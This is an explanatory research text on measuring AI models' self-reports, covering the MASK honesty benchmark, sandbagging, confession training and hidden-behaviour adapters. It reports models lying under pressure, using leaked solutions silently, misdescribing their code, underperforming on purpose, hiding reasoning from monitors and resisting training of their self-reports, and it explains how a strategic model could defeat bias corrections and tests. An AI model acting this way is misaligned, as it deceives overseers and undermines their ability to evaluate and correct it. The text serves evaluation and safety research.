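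Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not a reliable way to detect a shift in its self-ratings. If the model mentions a test in 96% of runs, only 4 runs in 100 are left for comparison. With a standard deviation of 10 points in the self-ratings, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a real shift of 8 could easily go unnoticed. Those 4 runs may also involve unusual tasks.

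The comparison also depends on being able to tell whether a model suspects a test, which may be getting harder. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. If written reasoning becomes a less complete record of what a model is thinking, a run with no mention of a test will be weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

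### Estimating the distortion in each setting

The most direct remedy is to estimate the distortion again in each setting where the self-report will be used. Balanced keying does this for acquiescence, and a small batch of graded answers may do it for confidence. Estimating social desirability bias requires a criterion in each setting, which is rarely available in ordinary use. OpenAI is now tracking the gap between evaluation and real use, but few outside researchers have access to the records needed to do this.

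If a new estimate is impossible, a researcher can average the distortion over several settings. Suppose it averages 5 points across settings, with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error (again, the root-mean-square error) is

- √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, with no correction
- √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, with a correction taken from one other setting
- √(3² + 3²/10), or 3.1 points, with the average correction from ten other settings.

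Estimating the correction from more settings reduces the error, but never below 3 points, because distortion in the new setting still differs from the average. If the standard deviation across settings were 6 points instead of 3, a correction from one other setting would increase the error on average, from 7.8 points to 8.5.

Diep's study contains a small example of a borrowed correction failing. To check the judge model, Diep labelled 200 replies by hand. The judge had wrongly marked 7 of 87 non-disclosing replies as disclosures, and had missed 2 of 113 real ones. The standard adjustment is

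true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

which has the same form as Warner's estimator for randomised response. But the judge marked only 3% to 4% of the neurosurgeon's first replies as disclosures in total. Subtracting a false-positive rate of 8% gives a true rate of about −5%, which is impossible. The judge must have made fewer such errors on those replies than the overall estimate implies.

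### Questions that don't look like a test

Another approach is to make the test resemble ordinary use closely enough that the distortion is the same in both. Asking one question at a time, as Salecha and colleagues did, is the simplest version. A researcher could also put a question about caution into the middle of a normal coding task. This works only while the purpose stays hidden. A well-known questionnaire item may reveal it, and a question such as "Do you feel pain?" stands out almost anywhere.

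Evaluators of AI agents have gone further by simulating whole deployments. AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often in this simulation than in the open-source tool it was based on. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in its simulation as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. The simulation could also predict how often a new model would misbehave after release.

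Neither project set out to correct self-reports, but a researcher could add self-report questions to such a simulation and measure behaviour alongside them. Equal suspicion makes equal distortion more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Even when a question no longer prompts a flattering answer, the answer may be uninformative. GPT-4's single-question scores show how hard it is to tell whether a model is answering candidly or has nothing to report.

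### Reporting a range

A researcher who has found self-ratings inflated by between 2 and 8 points can report a range instead of choosing one correction. A self-rating of 58 then becomes "50 to 56". This is more honest than a single corrected figure, and it shows when the self-report is too uncertain to support a decision.

How much trust the range deserves depends on the number of settings behind it. If a new setting is a random draw from the same population as *k* tested ones, the chance that its distortion falls between the lowest and highest already seen is

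(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)

With Diep's four professions, there is a 60% chance that disclosure in a fifth would fall within the observed range of 24% to 60%. A researcher would need 19 settings to raise that chance to 90%. Diep reports ranges, such as 24 to 34 points for the gap between the financial adviser and the neurosurgeon on the first question, but these account only for errors by the judge model, not for untested professions.

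The formula also assumes that ordinary use resembles the settings in the sample. If the model recognized all 19 settings as tests, its reports in them may share a distortion that is absent in ordinary use, and adding a twentieth test would only make the range look better supported. In at least one setting, the model should suspect a test no more often than it does in ordinary use.

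## Deliberate misreporting

A model that gives healthier answers when it recognizes a depression questionnaire may only be answering as its training favours. In other cases, researchers can show that a model holds one answer to be true but gives a false one to serve a goal or follow an instruction. This creates a new problem for corrections estimated from past answers, because the model can take the correction into account when it answers.

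### Evidence that a model knows better

A false answer isn't enough to show deliberate misreporting, since the model may just be wrong. Researchers can compare the false answer with the one the model gives to the same question when nothing is pushing it towards a falsehood. They can also train a behaviour into the model, so that they know the right answer to a question about it, or point to an ability the model has already demonstrated under other conditions.

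All of this evidence leaves some doubt. The neutral answer could also be false, a model can acquire a behaviour without being able to describe it, and a model that solved a problem once may fail the next time even if it tries. Researchers also have to show that the false answer serves an aim, for example by removing the incentive and checking whether the answer changes.

Checking a record of what the model did can also expose a false report. peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt a model to cheat, and an automated grader marked some runs as cheating. peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader because of how the model had described its solutions. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. The self-reports nearly led peralice to discard accurate evidence, though these results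 are tentative and don't establish that the misreporting was deliberate.

### The MASK benchmark

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the facts, for example by requesting a press statement for which the truth is inconvenient.

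The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions that should get matching answers if the model has a settled belief. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, a judge model identifies which version of the proposition the pressured statement supports and which the neutral answer supports, and a mismatch counts as a lie. The final labels matched hand labels in 86.4% of 150 cases.

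This design separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among the ten prominent models that Ren and colleagues listed, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

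The usual honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it. Suppose a model has no clear belief on 25 of 100 examples and lies on 30 of the others. Its honesty score is 70%, but it would be 60% if the score covered only the 75 examples where the model has a belief. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on the 500 private examples.

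The table combines that leaderboard with later results on the public examples. The later results come from *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of figures Anthropic published.

| Model | Examples | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | private | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | private | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | private | 72% |
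| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | private | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | private | 43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | public | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | public | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | public | 88% |
| Code World Model | public | about 45% |

Newer models do not always score higher on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. The drop came from system prompts that steered the model towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model described the claim as false in its written reasoning but went along with it, partly on the grounds that the request was low-harm.

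Whether that is a lie depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one doesn't believe with the intent that someone accept it as true, but they build the intent into the scenarios rather than checking for it in each response. A model that writes a conspiracy theory on request may be treating the task as fiction. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an automated lie detector with the same problem. When the task was to continue a user's draft containing a falsehood, 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms were cases that the benchmark's judge had labelled as making no commitment either way.

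Changing the definition can greatly change the score. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. In 2025 the company, then called xAI, had set a safety threshold of 50% dishonesty on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Both the models and the grading changed, so the fall from 71.9% to 1.90% doesn't show how much more honest the models became.

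MASK is mostly about facts in the world, but Ren and colleagues also collected two kinds of self-report. They took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous response had been truthful. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive responses. They also measured how much each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty tended to lie less often, with a correlation of about −0.5 when all examples were included.

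In MASK, asking again without the pressure can often recover an accurate answer, because the reason to lie is in the original prompt and the neutral question leaves it out. A model with an aim of its own would still have that aim when asked neutrally. It could give the same false answer all three times, and MASK would record the falsehood as the model's belief.

MASK also covers only false statements, so a model can mislead by omission without lowering its score. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose files mistakenly included the solutions. In 70.1% of cases, the model used a leaked solution without telling the user.

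### Underperformance on capability tests

A model can also misreport an ability by failing a test it could pass, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews experiments in which models did this under instruction or after training, sometimes imitating the overall results of a weaker model. The researchers knew the models had the ability because the same models showed it without the instruction, or when given a password. In other experiments, further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability.

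These experiments show that models can underperform convincingly, but the evidence that they tend to do so unprompted is weaker. In one experiment Mahran describes, researchers instructed Mistral Large to do its best but included a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly, and its score fell. It returned to full performance when they removed a statement that its answers were being monitored. In another study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appeared to underperform to further a goal they had acquired in training.

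Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. However, the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Why subtracting a bias fails

Suppose a questionnaire measures recklessness from 1 to 5, and past checks show that models rate themselves 0.9 points too high because of acquiescence. The researcher subtracts 0.9 from every score. An acquiescent model with a true level of 2.0 answers 2.9 on average, which the correction brings back to 2.0.

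Now suppose another model has a true level of 4.5, has information about the correction, and answers so as to appear cautious. To get a corrected score of 2.0, it answers 2.9. The correction works as designed and returns 2.0, which is 2.5 points too low. The model can do the same for any other fixed adjustment by working backwards from its target score to the answers that produce it.

Keeping the 0.9 secret would not help much. The model would probably answer 2.0, and the corrected score would be 1.1, which is even further from 4.5. Estimating the bias afresh from balanced keying doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can answer both kinds of item as a cautious but acquiescent respondent would:

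| Respondent | True level | Forward-keyed mean | Reverse-keyed mean | Corrected level | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, answers honestly | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| Reckless, answers strategically | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | +0.9 |

These two respondents give the same answers, so any scoring formula will give them the same result. The strategic model doesn't need the formula for balanced keying. It only has to answer as a cautious respondent would, with or without acquiescence. Coached people pass validity scales in much the same way, by imitating an honest person with a few ordinary faults.

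Researchers can correct a response style because it stays roughly the same however they use the scores. A strategic respondent changes its answers when the scoring changes, so past errors no longer predict future ones. Imitating a cautious respondent across hundreds of items takes skill, and the model may make mistakes in doing so, but researchers can't rely on this.

### False claims that testing can and cannot refute

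In October 2026, Mahran proved a result that makes part of this limit precise for a model's claims about whether it can tell two situations apart. Suppose an evaluator has a valid proof and a copy with an error in one step, and asks the model whether it can tell such a pair apart.

If the model falsely claims that it can tell the two proofs apart, the evaluator can refute the claim by presenting them separately and asking whether each is valid. Because the model can't tell them apart, it will give both the same answer unless it answers at random, and that answer is wrong for one of them. If it answers at random, the chance of getting both right is at most 1/4. If the evaluator presents each proof five times and the random answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is at most 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand.

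If the model falsely claims that it can't tell the proofs apart, no test of its behaviour can refute the claim. Suppose a second model really can't detect the error but is otherwise the same. The first model has all the information the second has and more, so it can ignore the extra information and answer exactly as the second would. If it does this every time, no evaluator can distinguish the two models by their answers.

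The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model's answer depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Mahran treats any randomness in sampling as part of the input.
- Two inputs are either distinguishable to the model or not, whereas real models may tell them apart only some of the time.
- To refute a false claim of ability, the evaluator has to test the right pair and be able to tell the two inputs apart itself. An evaluator who can't see the error in the proof can't grade the answers.
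- To sustain a false claim of inability, the model has to know how a model without the ability would answer, and has to be able to produce those answers.

Mahran accepts that the proof shows that such an imitation is possible, not that any model will attempt it. A real model may mistakenly respond differently to the two proofs in some other task, which would refute its claim. The result is also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A system that can copy its input word for word counts as distinguishing every input, even if it can't check a proof.

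Even with these limits, the asymmetry matters for safety testing. Evaluators often want to know that a model *can't* do something dangerous, but behavioural tests can't establish this without the model's cooperation. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on such tests has to assume this cooperation. The result doesn't cover retraining the model or examining its internal activity, because neither relies only on how the unchanged model answers.

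### Scoring rules that reward the truth

Economists and statisticians have tried to remove the motive to misreport by paying for accurate answers. A scoring rule is proper if respondents get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, which penalizes squared error, is an example.

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 70% chance of solving a problem. If it states 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it states 20%, the expected penalty is 0.46. In general, stating *q* when the estimate is *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty, here 0.25. The rule therefore encourages honesty only if the model's incentive to avoid this added penalty is stronger than its incentive to seem less capable.

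A second loophole exists when the model controls the outcome. A model that states a 0% chance of success and then fails on purpose gets a penalty of zero, which is lower than the honest model's 0.21. Proper scoring assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, as in predicting rain.

Many self-reports have no outcome to score against. For such questions, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

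ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

so respondents do well if their answer is more common than people expected. If 30% admit to something and the typical prediction was 15%, an admission earns ln 2, or 0.69. A denial earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The method relies on people who have done something expecting it to be more common than others do, so that to them the true answer looks like the one others will underestimate.

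In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this with more than 2,000 psychologists, promising donations to charity that depended on how truthful the answers were. With this incentive, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% without it. There was no independent record of who had falsified data, so the higher figure may not be more accurate.

It is unclear what could replace the donation for a language model. A prompt can promise points or money, but when Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers would earn money for entities they preferred, the models' accuracy barely changed. The truth serum also requires many respondents with different private information, which copies of one model don't have. Answering truthfully is the best strategy only if the other respondents do so too, so models trained to give the same denial could all keep giving it.

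Developers can reward a model during training, but the reward changes how the model answers in future instead of giving the existing model a reason to disclose what it knows.

### Training models to admit misconduct

OpenAI has used this kind of reward to train a model to admit when it breaks instructions. In December 2025 it described a version of GPT-5 that follows its answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it obeyed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. OpenAI reported an average 4.4% chance, across evaluations designed to provoke misconduct, that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess.

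That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. If it broke instructions in half of the cases, 4.4% would mean it hid about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of the cases, it would have hidden 44%.

Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan tested in 2025 whether such training generalizes. They trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, then gave them prompts with a hidden objective and questioned them about it. The untrained model lied, and questioning it detected none of the hidden objectives. After training, detection was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

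This is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's finding that training on one kind of self-prediction did not generalize broadly. The difference may be that the objective is in the model's prompt, so training only has to get the model to disclose it. That kind of training can't give a model information it lacks.

Someone also has to judge which admissions are true. If the judge misses a violation, training rewards the model for denying it. The method is therefore least reliable for misconduct that the judge can't detect, which is where an admission would be most useful. A model might also learn to confess whenever a question sounds like an accusation. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often notes that it may answer questions about its welfare positively only because of its training, and it most consistently refuses consent to training that shapes its self-reports.

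### Adapters for disclosing hidden behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues (2026) instead attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model they wanted to question. They trained many copies of a model to have known quirks, such as steering every conversation towards stapling. They then trained a single adapter on some of these copies so that each would describe its own quirk. With the adapter attached, 50 of 56 copies left out of its training described their quirks correctly. On a separate test that included models trained to hide their behaviour, the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

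A much smaller version of the adapter kept about 69% of the full version's performance. This suggests that the copies already contained much of the information and that the adapter mostly helped them include it in their output. Mahran's result doesn't rule out the adapter's success, because the adapter changes the model.

However, the adapter also produced false confessions from models that had no quirk. In follow-up experiments with the published adapter, starting the model's reply with misleading words made correct confessions far less frequent. The original model produced similar false confessions without the adapter, so the adapter may not be their cause. Steering the model towards the character of a spy, without using any examples of confessions, detected quirks about as often as the adapter did. The adapter may therefore work partly by putting the model into a role that calls for disclosures,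 even when it has nothing to disclose.

As with social desirability scales, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the hidden behaviour is rare. An auditor can use the confessions as leads, but needs to check each one against what the model does.

### What consistency checks can still do

A strategic model can give consistent false answers, so consistency doesn't show that a report is true. But if a model says it never uses a forbidden tool and later describes using it, at least one of the statements is wrong. The researcher should then stop relying on the report, but can't tell from the contradiction which statement is wrong, or whether the model lied or made a mistake. Similarly, when a model's answers to neutral prompts conflict, MASK records no belief instead of choosing one of the answers.

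Checks are stronger when they include a source that the model can't influence. Mahran proves that if a model controls one source and the evaluator compares it with others that stay accurate, the model can successfully misreport only the differences that all the other sources miss. Suppose a tamper-proof log records whether a model ran its tests but not whether they passed. The evaluator can use the log to catch a model that falsely claims to have run the tests, but not one that ran them, saw them fail and claims that they passed.

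Asking the model to explain its report doesn't provide independent evidence, because the model writes the explanation too. Written reasoning has the same weakness, though a model that alters its reasoning to hide something may also change its answer by accident. In experiments that Mahran cites, a monitor looked for answers that didn't fit the reasoning. Models that knew about the monitor and tried to hide their underperformance got past it in 16% to 36% of otherwise successful attempts, so it still caught most of them. When the models didn't know about it, the figure was 2% to 6%.

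Researchers also need to test such checks on honest but weak models. Mahran shows that a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment can flag every honestly weak model and miss every model that perfectly imitates a model as capable as the evaluator. The detector could appear to work well if researchers tested it only on models that were hiding something and made mistakes. Also testing it on models that lack the ability would show how often it wrongly flags honest ones.
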